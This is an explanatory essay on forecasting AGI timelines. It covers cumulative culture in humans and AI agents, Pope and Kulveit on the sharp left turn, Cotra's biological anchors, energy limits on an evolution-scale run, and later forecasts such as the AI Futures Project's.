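The experiment is imperfect evidence for this. The experimenters were human, so the apes had to read the signals of another species. The children had already been using language for about a year, so some of their social skill may have come from culture. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and a toddler who matches a much older chimpanzee at physical tasks may well go on to overtake it, even without much help from culture.

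The tasks may also be too coarse to detect differences in physical intelligence. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised that the monkeys did about as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. If these tasks can't separate monkeys from apes, equal scores for chimpanzees and toddlers are only weak evidence that the two are equally intelligent. The large gap in the social tasks is harder to dismiss.

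MacLean (2016) distinguishes explaining what culture did for human thinking from explaining how humans became so cultural. A rerun of genetic evolution has to solve only the second problem. The apes in the experiment had grown up in close contact with people but still scored half as well as toddlers on the social tasks. So something in human genes seems to be necessary for absorbing human culture, even if it is a small part of what makes an adult capable.

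### Population size and lost techniques

If culture holds much of human ability, a group could become less capable without genetic change. Henrich proposed in 2004 that this had happened in Tasmania, which rising seas had cut off from mainland Australia. According to Cognition and Culture's *Article for December* (2016), he wanted to explain a decline in cultural complexity between the start of the Holocene, nearly 12,000 years ago, and European contact.

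In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, and a larger group is more likely to contain one of those. The average change in skill per generation is

β × (ln N + 0.58) − α

Here N is the number of learners, α measures how much skill a typical copy loses, and β measures how much copies vary. If α is 7.5 times β, for example, skill improves in groups of more than about 1,000 learners and declines in smaller ones. In a declining group, complicated techniques deteriorate most because α is larger for them.

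In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten island societies in Oceania. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71 kinds of tool, while Malekula, with about 1,100, had 13. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tool and more complicated ones. But ten societies are a small sample, and islands with more people may also have had more varied fishing grounds or more trade.

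The archaeological evidence is disputed. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) criticises the models. According to Leiden University's summary of the paper, *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), the Tasmanian record doesn't fit the models' predictions, and no data show that modern human behaviour emerged when populations were growing. The same four researchers made a broader case in *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016).

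Laboratory experiments give better evidence that access to other people matters. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe experiments in which groups of volunteers learned to tie climbing knots or edit an image, then taught the next group. Some learners had more teachers than others. By the last round, the worst performer among those with more teachers did better than the best performer among those with fewer. But these tasks had known solutions, so the experiments are better evidence of how groups keep techniques than of how they invent them.

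More contact can sometimes slow progress, because if everyone hears about a solution at once, they may all adopt it and stop developing alternatives that would eventually have been better. Henrich and Muthukrishna give the example of electric cars, which made up more than a third of American production in 1900 but nearly disappeared after Ford's Model T beat them on price and range.

### What no individual knows

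Some knowledge is spread across a group, with no member holding all of it. Institutions are lasting rules and organisations, such as markets, laws, schools and science, that preserve this knowledge and coordinate the people who hold it.

- **Division of labour** lets a society know more than any one brain could learn. A doctor can prescribe a drug without knowing how to make it, and the chemist who makes it doesn't have to diagnose anyone.
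- **Prices** summarise information that nobody has in full. In an example from the economist Friedrich Hayek, a shortage of tin raises its price, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.
- **Scientific checking** allows people to rely on results they haven't tested. Henrich and Muthukrishna observe that most of their readers reject witchcraft as an explanation for illness without ever having reviewed the evidence. Earlier generations did the filtering for them.
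- **Tacit routines** are skills that people learn by working with someone who already has them. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite research by César Hidalgo, Ricardo Hausmann and others which found that countries can't innovate in an industry unless they already have related ones. The researchers attribute this to know-how that no manual can convey.

The knowledge stored in culture and institutions affects what an AI system has to do to count as AGI. An AI system that replaces one engineer can rely on the same suppliers, colleagues, standards and prices that the engineer did. Transformative AI could require more, if it has to reorganise whole industries whose methods nobody fully understands. In either case, comparing an AI system with a single brain leaves out much of what makes a person productive.

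### Pope's explanation of the human leap

Humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. Some AI researchers expect a similar "sharp left turn", in which AI systems suddenly become much more capable. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that culture explains humans' rapid progress and that this explanation doesn't apply to AI.

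He begins with how much other animals lose when they die. An animal learns throughout its life, but in his account almost none of this reaches the next generation, which inherits only genes. Humans can pass some of it on. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 updates per second × 6.3 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 1.2 billion updates

Selection makes only one update to the genes in that time. If just one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the shared culture, he says, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

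The calculation makes the rough assumption that a brain update and a generation of selection are equally informative. If each brain update is worth one bit, culture keeps about 120,000 bits per generation. That is 120,000 times the one-bit limit that Worden defends for selection, but only 200 times the 600 bits that Hledík and colleagues' mathematical bound allows in one example. Much of what people learn, such as how to speak, also isn't new. Even so, a factor of 200 would be enough for culture to overtake genes quickly.

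Pope thinks AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. Each animal in effect went through billions of steps of learning, but the result was lost when it died, and evolution then made only one small change to the genes. Developers put most of their computation into training one large model and keep what it learns. They train each new model from scratch, but it uses so much more computation than the last one that reusing the old computation would save relatively little. Pope therefore sees no reason to expect a leap like the human one. He allows that AI progress could become very fast for other reasons, such as AI systems contributing to AI research.

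He thinks human ability is broad because people spent centuries expanding and improving what later generations could learn from, not because of a small change in the brain. If he is right, we can't use the speed of human history to forecast AI, and AI systems should become more general gradually, as their training covers more kinds of work.

### Kulveit's reply

Jan Kulveit wrote *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* in reply to Pope's post, after the post won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy. He argues that animals already had many ways to pass on information without genes. Parents influence their young through teaching, hormones and conditions in the womb, and beavers leave dams to their descendants. About 10% of the neurons in two regions of a monkey's brain are mirror neurons, which respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another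 do the same. Kulveit thinks these neurons could carry a lot of information from parent to child. He doubts that evolution would have left such a large benefit unused if the channel already existed.

A commenter replied that none of these channels can transmit much general knowledge about the world without language. The weak evidence for imitation in great apes also counts against Kulveit on this point. Even if monkeys have neurons that respond to what others do, apes may not be able to use such neurons to learn a complicated technique by watching.

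Kulveit makes a stronger point about the cause of the change, suggesting that culture may have started a new evolutionary search, in which ideas spread from brain to brain and the useful ones survived. This search could then have found fire, symbolic language and trade. He imagines a world in which the first self-spreading idea is a spell of exactly 128 bits that greatly improves survival. In that world, our ancestors might have had plenty of capacity to pass on knowledge and lacked only the spell. Progress would then be sudden, and nobody could predict it by measuring how much each generation passes on.

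A simple model shows how a sudden change could also come from a gradual one. Suppose each generation discovers k new ideas unaided, and the stock of older ideas changes by a factor r, which allows both for what people forget and for new ideas that build on old ones:

next generation's stock = r × current stock + k

If r is below 1, the stock levels off at k / (1 − r), which is 10k when r is 0.9 and 100k when r is 0.99. If r is 1.01, the stock eventually doubles every 70 generations. A slightly better memory or a slightly clearer language could therefore be the difference between a species whose tools hardly change and one that builds cities. Kulveit similarly describes the start of cultural evolution as the point where each idea produces more than one new copy on average.

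It's hard to tell which account is right by studying modern humans, because selection has acted on them for about 10,000 generations in a world shaped by culture. Kulveit compares this to dogs. Chihuahuas are more loyal than wolves, but that doesn't mean their wild ancestors were this loyal before people bred them. Similarly, human children are unusually good at absorbing knowledge, which doesn't show that this ability started the human leap.

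Another commenter thinks the most dramatic change came much later, with farming, which began independently in about six places. People in all of these places already had modern brains, which suggests that culture or climate mattered more for that change than a new mutation. This is weaker evidence about what made cumulative culture possible.

### Content or design

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued about much the same question in 2008, in a series of blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They disagreed about whether a single AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, because a better design for thinking can improve everything else. Hanson thought that most ability comes from a huge number of small pieces of knowledge, which no single project could gather so quickly.

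Yudkowsky argued that people underestimate the brain's design because they can't observe it working. They notice what they know, but not the circuits that let them use it. He said one has to look at a chimpanzee to see those circuits vary. He also cited older AI programs that researchers had filled with large numbers of facts by hand. Without the right algorithms to use those facts, the programs did no more than a tape recorder playing back human words.

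He saw little sign that brain designs became harder to improve near the human level. A human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and human evolution didn't stall before reaching that size. This is some reason to expect AI to move quickly from an ape's level to a person's. But it doesn't rule out a lucky last step, because people would look back on a successful history whether success had been likely or not.

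In *Debating Yudkowsky*, written after a live debate in 2011, Hanson named culture as the key human advantage. He thought it brings only minor benefits until a species has enough supporting features, such as language, free hands and a wide range of habitats. After that, knowledge that used to be lost with each death can accumulate. He explained chimpanzees' failure to fit into human society by pointing out that people have domesticated very few species, clever or not. But that doesn't explain why apes raised by people do so much worse than toddlers at social learning.

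Language models are evidence for part of each position. Most of their knowledge comes from human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content. A commenter under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* made this point, saying that the most useful systems rely heavily on imitating human experts. The commenter added that these systems mostly don't create new knowledge, which is no longer a safe generalisation now that AlphaEvolve has improved on published mathematics. But typing in facts didn't work, and progress depended on a general design that could learn from text. Hanson had cited Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, as an example of the right emphasis, though he admitted it didn't yet learn fast.

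### What text saves

Training on text gives an AI system a large part of what human culture has accumulated. All the people who have ever lived have done about 10^35 FLOP of thinking, and that thinking produced all of human culture. Reinventing culture from nothing, with learners as good as people, might therefore take up to 10^35 FLOP, which puts a rough limit on how much computation training on text saves. An efficient search might need far less, because most of this thinking had nothing to do with invention.

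| Starting point | Computation | Effect of adding 10^35 FLOP for culture |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun of evolution (evolution anchor) | 10^41 FLOP | Increases the total by a millionth |
| One lifetime of learning (lifetime anchor) | 10^24 FLOP | Increases the total 100 billion times |

Culture therefore hardly matters to an upper bound based on evolution, but it matters a great deal to the lifetime anchor, which assumes that AGI will need about as much computation as one human lifetime. A person can become an engineer in 30 years only because earlier people worked out what engineers now learn. The lifetime anchor is plausible for AI because developers can supply the same knowledge in books, code and recorded conversations.

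Experiments with language models suggest that learners can inherit abilities they couldn't have developed alone. In *GlossoGen* (2026), AI agents invented new languages while working together. Only sufficiently strong models could develop a language, but weaker models could learn some of these languages from stronger ones. The wheel was similarly hard to invent and easy to copy. But some of the languages couldn't be passed on, so a weak model can't necessarily learn everything a strong one discovers.

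The saving is greatest for abilities that people have written about at length, so AI should reach human level sooner in mathematics or programming than in work that leaves few records. The saving is smaller for unsolved problems, where an AI system has to make and check its own discoveries.

### What nobody wrote down

Text usually records the result of work more fully than the work itself. A scientific paper describes the experiment that succeeded but may leave out the ten that failed, and a company's handbook doesn't record whose advice the staff actually follow. If AGI has to do research or office work as well as an experienced person, it may have to learn on the job what the text leaves out, which would delay its arrival.

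The delay would come mainly from the time it takes to gain real-world experience. At the brain's estimated 10^15 FLOP/s, a year of learning takes 3 × 10^22 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4. But an AI would still need a year to get a year's experience in a factory, because the machines, customers and colleagues don't speed up. Some feedback, such as whether a new product sells, may take even longer.

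AI systems would have a large advantage over apprentices if each copy could keep what it learns on the job and pass it on to the others. A company has to train each new employee, but only one copy of an AI system would need to learn a routine. Many copies could also work in different factories at once and combine what they learn. Tacit knowledge would then be a better reason to expect slow progress at first in each kind of work than slow progress everywhere for decades.

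Kulveit doubted that the AI systems of 2023 could pass on what they learned, as human culture does. When a conversation ended, GPT-4, like GPT-3, lost what it had learned in it, much as an animal's learning disappears when it dies. This is a good objection to Pope's claim that AI developers have no large source of waste to eliminate. Developers keep what a model learns in training, but they may lose most of what its copies learn in use.

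### Culture among AI systems

A system can get around this by leaving notes for its successors. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much such notes preserve, using 56 small text games with hidden rules, such as a machine with dials, buttons and lamps that stops if the player presses things in the wrong order. A 300-character note was long enough to explain each game. A reference model won 0.6% of games without a note and 95.8% with a note written by the game's designer.

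The experiment compared one agent that played a game eight times with chains of eight agents that played once each. The layout changed every time but the rules stayed the same, so remembering the exact moves did not help.

| Who plays | What the next player starts with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, eight times | Its whole history | The standard for comparison |
| Eight agents | The complete record of earlier games | As good as the single agent |
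| Eight agents | A 300-character note, written from the complete record | Recovered 70% to 82% of the loss where it was largest, though a weaker model gained less |
| Eight agents | A 300-character note, written from the previous note and one game | After eight games, about where the single agent was after four |

All six models that Liu tested learned more slowly in the ordinary chain, shown in the last row. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries. A player might leave a clue out of the note because it made no sense yet, so a later player who could have understood it never saw it. Asking the models to record their evidence or keep a structured list hardly helped.

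People may be better at this. Liu based the design on an experiment by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, in which chains of people left messages about unfamiliar video games and learned about as fast as individuals who kept playing. The games and rules differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Unlike people, AI agents can also hand over the complete record. This eliminated the loss in Liu's games, but a record of years of work in a company would be much harder to store and search than one of eight short games.

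An AI culture also needs to reject mistakes. In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, Zhuang (2025) had groups of small language models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters each, solve mathematical problems, check each other's answers, save the ones that passed, and train on them. Their scores rose by an average of 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points and came closer to those of models with more than 70 billion parameters. When Zhuang removed parts of the system, checking by other models proved to be the main cause of the accumulated improvement. Training on the saved answers sustained it over later rounds.

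Like AlphaEvolve, this method needs a reliable test. Models that can't distinguish good business advice from bad may save and spread both equally efficiently. Peer review, markets and other institutions do some of this checking for people, and an AI culture would need to use them or develop its own.

Larger or smarter models may not be enough to produce a culture. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes simulated societies of language-model agents that could create lasting objects and build on each other's work. Some societies developed rules and forms of government, but others collapsed or stopped accumulating anything. The outcome depended on whether the pressures of the environment, the agents' mental limits and their shared objects worked together. Anyone who wants AI systems to develop a culture therefore has to design the right conditions for it, much as they would have to design the right world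 to rerun evolution.

If those conditions exist, AI culture could develop much faster than ours did. Humans have had roughly 12,000 generations in 300,000 years. AI systems that passed on what they had learned every hour would do so 12,000 times in 500 days. Progress wouldn't speed up in proportion, because many discoveries depend on slow experiments, and passing on knowledge every hour only helps if there is something new to pass on. Identical copies of one model may also produce ideas that are too similar, and if they share everything at once, they could all settle on the same mediocre solution.

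Pope expects AI systems that find their own training data, or help with AI research, to speed up progress less abruptly than culture did for humans. That is plausible while people still do most of the work of checking and passing on what AI systems discover. But in the simple model of knowledge, a small improvement in retention can have a large effect if it raises r from just below 1 to just above it. Liu's results suggest such improvements are possible, since the same models lost much less when their notes came from the full record. Nobody has measured r for AI systems doing real research, so we don't know how close they are to the point where their knowledge would keep growing without human help.

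## From a computation requirement to a date

Genes, books and code all reduce the computation that an AI project has to do for itself. To turn whatever requirement remains into a year, a forecaster also has to know how much computation a project can afford now and how fast that amount is growing:

years to wait = log₁₀(requirement / amount affordable now) / log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

The date depends on the logarithm of the requirement, so at a given growth rate, a requirement a thousand times larger only adds a fixed number of years. The delay is three years if affordable computation grows tenfold a year, and 20 years if it grows 41% a year. Disagreements about growth can therefore move a date as much as disagreements about biology.

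### Moore's law on a fixed budget

Shulman and Bostrom used a growth rate of one order of magnitude every 6.7 years, or 41% a year. At that rate, the K computer's successors would need about 120 years to reach the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range for the computing power needed to replay evolution in one year, and 188 years to reach the top. They thought that more machines, specialised chips or a longer run would contribute only a few more orders of magnitude.

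This extrapolation leaves out the rapid growth since 2012 in spending per training run and in the efficiency of algorithms, which need less and less computation to get the same result. Shulman and Bostrom did discuss better search methods, but they treated them as a one-off reduction in computation of unknown size, so their calculation doesn't include a yearly rate of improvement.

### Cotra's model

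Cotra replaced the single requirement with a probability distribution and the single growth rate with three. Her procedure, as Epoch AI summarises it, has four steps:

1. Choose several biological hypotheses about how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, and give each one a range.
2. Weight the hypotheses, and keep back 10% for the possibility that all of them are far too low.
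3. For each year from 2025 to 2100, estimate how much computation the best-funded project could buy, and how far better algorithms have reduced the requirement.
4. Add up the share of the distribution that the project could afford. That share is the probability that transformative AI is affordable by that year.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Median requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 5% | 10^28 |
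| Neural network, short horizon | 15% | 10^32 |
| Genome anchor | 10% | 10^33 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 20% | 10^37 |
| Evolution anchor | 10% | 10^41 |
| All of these are far too low | 10% | none given |

The three neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight. They are based on a network that does as much computation as a human brain for each second of experience, with as many parameters as present networks of that size have. How much experience it needs depends partly on its effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change made the network better or worse. This may be a few seconds of reading for a network that predicts the next word, and could be months for one that plans research projects. Cotra's short horizons run from one second to about 17 minutes, her medium ones to about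 12 days, and her long ones to about 32 years. She considered horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in her model.

For the years after 2025, she assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country. Algorithmic progress would halve the computation requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors. Before any of these limits apply, the three trends together increase the effective computation of the largest training run by about 2.5x a year.

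The model gives a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Its median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### What a 10% weight on evolution does

In Cotra's model, more spending and cheaper chips alone never make 10^41 FLOP affordable. She estimated that 10^24 FLOP cost about $10 million in 2019, which is 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Making hardware a million times cheaper raises that to 10^23. If the American economy grows tenfold by 2100, 1% of it will be about $2 trillion, which would buy 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Better algorithms would still have to reduce the requirement by a factor of 500,000.

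The evolution anchor therefore adds almost nothing to the probability of early dates. Giving it weight leaves less for the other anchors, which lowers the probability for every year this century. The table shows the estimated effect of changing the evolution anchor's weight while keeping the other weights in proportion. The estimates set its contribution before 2100 to zero, which slightly exaggerates the effect.

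| Weight on the evolution anchor | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 52% | 87% |
| 3% | 9% | 51% | 84% |
| 10% (Cotra) | 8% | 47% | 78% |
| 30% | 6% | 37% | 61% |

In Cotra's model, removing the anchor moves the median only two or three years, from 2052 to about 2049. It has a much larger effect on the late tail, reducing the probability that transformative AI is still unaffordable in 2100 from 22% to about 13%. Most of that 13% comes from the 10% Cotra reserved for the possibility that every anchor is too low.

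### Waiting for 10^41 FLOP

The same calculation can start from recent training runs. The largest published estimate for a single run is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 14.3 orders of magnitude below 10^41. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives two current growth rates, which John Crox took from Epoch's data for a 2025 review of AI forecasts. The physical computation in the largest runs grows 3.6x a year. Algorithmic progress makes each operation about 3.0 times as useful each year, so effective compute, the product of the two, grows 10.7x a year.

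| Requirement (FLOP) | Years at 1.41x a year (Shulman and Bostrom) | Years at 3.6x (physical) | Years at 10.7x (effective) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^37, the long-horizon anchor | 69 | 19 | 10 |
| 10^41, the evolution anchor | 96 | 26 | 14 |
| 10^43, if luck multiplies it by 100 | 109 | 29 | 16 |
| 10^49, with a Minecraft computer for every worm | 149 | 40 | 22 |

Counting from 2026, the evolution anchor comes within reach in about 2052 at the slower of the two current rates and about 2040 at the faster one. Even very large corrections to the FLOP requirement change the date by relatively few years. For example, adding a computer that can run Minecraft for every worm multiplies the requirement by about 100 million but delays the date by only 8 to 14 years at these rates.

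Whether the faster rate applies depends on what the 10^41 FLOP stands for. Cotra used it as a guess at what deep learning would need with the algorithms of 2020, and progress in deep learning does reduce that requirement. But if the figure is the computation needed to actually rerun evolution, progress in deep learning may not reduce it.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates for language models, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halves every six to eight months. For computer vision, Epoch AI uses a historical rate of improvement of 0.4 orders of magnitude, or about 2.5x, a year. Both rates are for neural networks that work with text or images, and a better way to train a language model doesn't reduce the computation needed to simulate a worm. Methods of evolutionary search also improve. EGGROLL, for example, made evolution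 strategies a hundred times faster on large models. But nobody has measured a yearly trend for the evolution of minds.

Forecasters also risk counting the same saving twice. Someone who has already reduced the 10^41 FLOP requirement by eight orders of magnitude because backpropagation beats blind search can't reduce it again for algorithmic progress that consists of better ways to use backpropagation.

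### Money and energy

Even growth of 3.6x a year can't continue for 26 years without an extraordinary change in the economy. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computation and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annualised $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it is growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, Anthropic's total spending would pass Cotra's limit of one per cent of American GDP, now around $300 billion, in a year and a half. Her limit applies to a single training run, but even a run that took a tenth of the company's spending would reach it in about three years.

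Once spending reaches its limit, physical computation can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper and the economy expands. With Cotra's rate for chip prices and 3% economic growth, the remaining 12 or 13 orders of magnitude would take almost another century. This is close to Shulman and Bostrom's answer, because the growth in spending they left out can't go on for long.

Energy is a more serious obstacle. A current AI chip does roughly 10^12 FLOP per joule, so a run of 10^41 FLOP would take about 10^29 joules. The world uses about 6 × 10^20 joules a year, so that is enough for around 170 million years at the present rate. All the sunlight that reaches the Earth would take nearly 20,000 years to supply that much energy.

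Animals needed less power because their nervous systems are efficient and they had hundreds of millions of years, while an engineer wants the answer within a few years. If the worms in Cotra's estimate were as efficient as a human brain, together they used about 2 × 10^11 watts, a hundredth of the power people use today.

Better chips would help, but only up to a physical limit. At room temperature, with 100 to 1,000 bit erasures per operation, the Landauer limit allows at most about 3 × 10^18 FLOP per joule. Chips that reached this limit would still need 50 years of the world's energy to do 10^41 FLOP. To finish in a year on 1% of the world's energy for that year, a project would also have to cut the number of operations by a factor of at least 5,000. Only computers that avoid erasing information or run at very low temperatures could do better, and nobody has built one that could train an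 AI system.

The 10.7x rate doesn't avoid the energy problem either. After 14 years, effective compute would reach 10^41 FLOP, with physical computation at about 3 × 10^34 FLOP and better algorithms making up the difference. On present chips, that run would use as much energy as the world uses in about 45 years.

These calculations are a reason not to use 10^41 FLOP to set a latest date for AGI. An upper bound on the computation required gives an upper bound on the date only if someone can eventually afford to run the evolutionary search, and no one could without greatly reducing the computation it needs.

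### Whether biology constrains an engineer

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay. He argued that the amount of computation in a brain, or in all of evolution, does not determine how much an engineered system needs, because the engineered system may work quite differently. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he also expected a change in methods too large to count as ordinary algorithmic progress. He thought that if deep learning could not produce AGI until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better before then. He therefore expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, without having to say which method would succeed.

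A change of method could also mean a later date. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Jennifer Lin expects that the need for a new paradigm could add well over 30 years, because she doubts that present methods are on a path to transformative AI. She and Yudkowsky agree that AGI may need ideas nobody has yet, but disagree about how soon someone will have them. Estimates of evolution's computation based on nematode counts can't resolve that disagreement.

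Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and writes Cold Takes, replied to Yudkowsky that the anchors are useful for setting bounds on timelines, even if they can't pinpoint a date. He called Cotra's forecast the most informative one he knew for transformative AI, but warned that its complexity and many uncertain assumptions make it less reliable. His reply answers Yudkowsky's main objection, since a better design than evolution's would only put the true requirement further below the bound. The reply works well for the lower anchors, but for 10^41 FLOP it also needs an argument that someone will be able to supply the energy.

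The blogger Nostalgebraist made the related criticism that Cotra's model largely repackages an assumption that Moore's law will continue. If computing power grows exponentially forever, a project can eventually afford any amount of computation, even for something as absurd as simulating 500 million years of evolution. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that the model is still useful because it calculates when the required computation becomes affordable. His reply is convincing for requirements that projects might meet within a decade or two, since present trends could hold that long, but Nostalgebraist's criticism is more convincing for the evolution anchor, which needs such growth to continue far longer.

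Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, kept Cotra's framework and changed the inputs. He cut the weight of the evolution anchor from 10% to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient. That change raises the probability by 2100 from 78% to about 84% and brings the median forward by about two years (see the earlier table). His other criticisms mattered more. He had two more years of data than Cotra and expected faster algorithmic progress. He also thought her model was overconfident because it treated progress in algorithms and prices as single numbers when both were uncertain.

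In 2022, Jacob Cannell based a forecast on the computation a brain performs while learning, rather than on evolution's total. He compared 17 brains, parts of brains and artificial neural networks on this measure and argued that it predicts their rank in intelligence. He estimated 10^11 operations for the worm *C. elegans*, 10^17 for a honeybee, 2 × 10^22 for a raven, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 and 10^25 for a human. Extending the trend in training computation, he expected AI to match people between 2026 and 2032, and he gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2032.

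Cannell left evolution out because he thinks the human brain is an ordinary primate brain, scaled up and trained for longer, so there is no special design for engineers to rediscover. A weakness of his comparison is that he chose the examples himself, and that it is hard to rank a video-game program against a lizard. He also knew that computation alone isn't enough, and his table includes the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, which had performed 5 × 10^28 operations without learning anything.

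The largest training runs have now used about 50 times Cannell's figure for a human. Yet when Epoch AI tested six leading models on real tasks from its own work in November 2026, none met the standard it sets for employees. This is evidence against a simple match between training computation and human ability, but it doesn't refute Cannell's forecast, which runs to 2032 and takes into account the need for new algorithms.

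### What Cotra's forecast got wrong

By 2026, enough had happened to check some of Cotra's inputs, though not the anchors themselves. Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 in 2022. In 2023, Tom Davidson extended her model to include AI systems speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox then compared the assumptions in both models with what had happened since 2020, and Alexander based his retrospective on Crox's figures.

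Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. They did not account for developers training their models for longer. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they estimated at about 30% a year, compared with 200% in Epoch's figures.

This error arose because Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition. It found that by 2019 a network needed 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, a well-known system from 2012, which is a halving every 16 months. She then assumed an even slower rate, because researchers can work directly on an image benchmark but nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Later research found that the measured rate can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet had become easy by 2019, so it left little room for improvement, while tasks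 at the limit of what AI could do left much more.

Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* noted early on that she had put most of her effort into the computation requirement, which spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little into prices, spending and algorithms.

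Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but that it grew 10.7x. The rates Epoch AI lists for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5x, so the gap may be larger than he suggests. Either way, algorithmic progress accounts for more than half of the gap.

He argues that the choice of anchors hardly affected the result, because the very high and very low ones cancelled out. He considers a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days the most plausible anchor, and using only that one would barely change the model's dates. The strange calculation about nematodes therefore had little effect on the headline forecast.

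But faster growth explains only part of the change. According to Alexander, Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch's numbers. Crox reports that the growth figures alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest came from cutting the computation needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, which Crox did because he estimated that the systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. So the retrospective shows that Cotra's growth rates were too low, but nobody can check whether her requirements were too high until someone builds AGI.

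Alexander also assessed Cotra's critics. No new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared by 2026, but his argument for dates before 2050 looked sound because deep learning had advanced faster than Cotra expected. Nostalgebraist had briefly mentioned the rate of algorithmic progress as a second example of a number Cotra had barely researched, and it turned out to be the number that mattered most.

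### What forecasters use now

In 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt reported a survey in which Cotra's report was the second most common source that people deferred to on AI timelines, after their own understanding. Ahuja and Schmidt already thought the report was less useful than it had been in 2020, because forecasters could now extrapolate from what AI systems were doing. Most detailed forecasts since then have used that approach.

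The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, updates its forecasts every few months. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system good enough that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a narrower achievement than AGI. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

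Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, combined three ways of estimating how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs:

- **Task length.** METR, a research organisation, measures the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete, in the time a skilled person would take. The difficulty is that nobody knows what length corresponds to replacing all the engineers, or whether any finite length would.
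- **Coding speed-up.** This is how much faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. The forecasters trust this measure most, although the estimates rely heavily on what employees say about themselves.
- **Revenue.** The leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on an index of AI capabilities. Revenue also depends on other things, such as profit margins and how much computation the company reserves for customers.

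A simplified version of the speed-up method shows how the forecast works. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the gain above 1x was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20x. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19:

5 months × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

That leads to May 2028. The date depends less on the first estimate than one might expect. If the speed-up in August was only 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the wait would be 44 months and the date would move to 2030. A change in the doubling time matters more because it stretches the whole forecast.

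All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. It is only a modest reason, because the forecasters chose the parameters themselves, and AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have unconsciously favoured the answers they already expected. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

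The group also compares events with its own scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. At that speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

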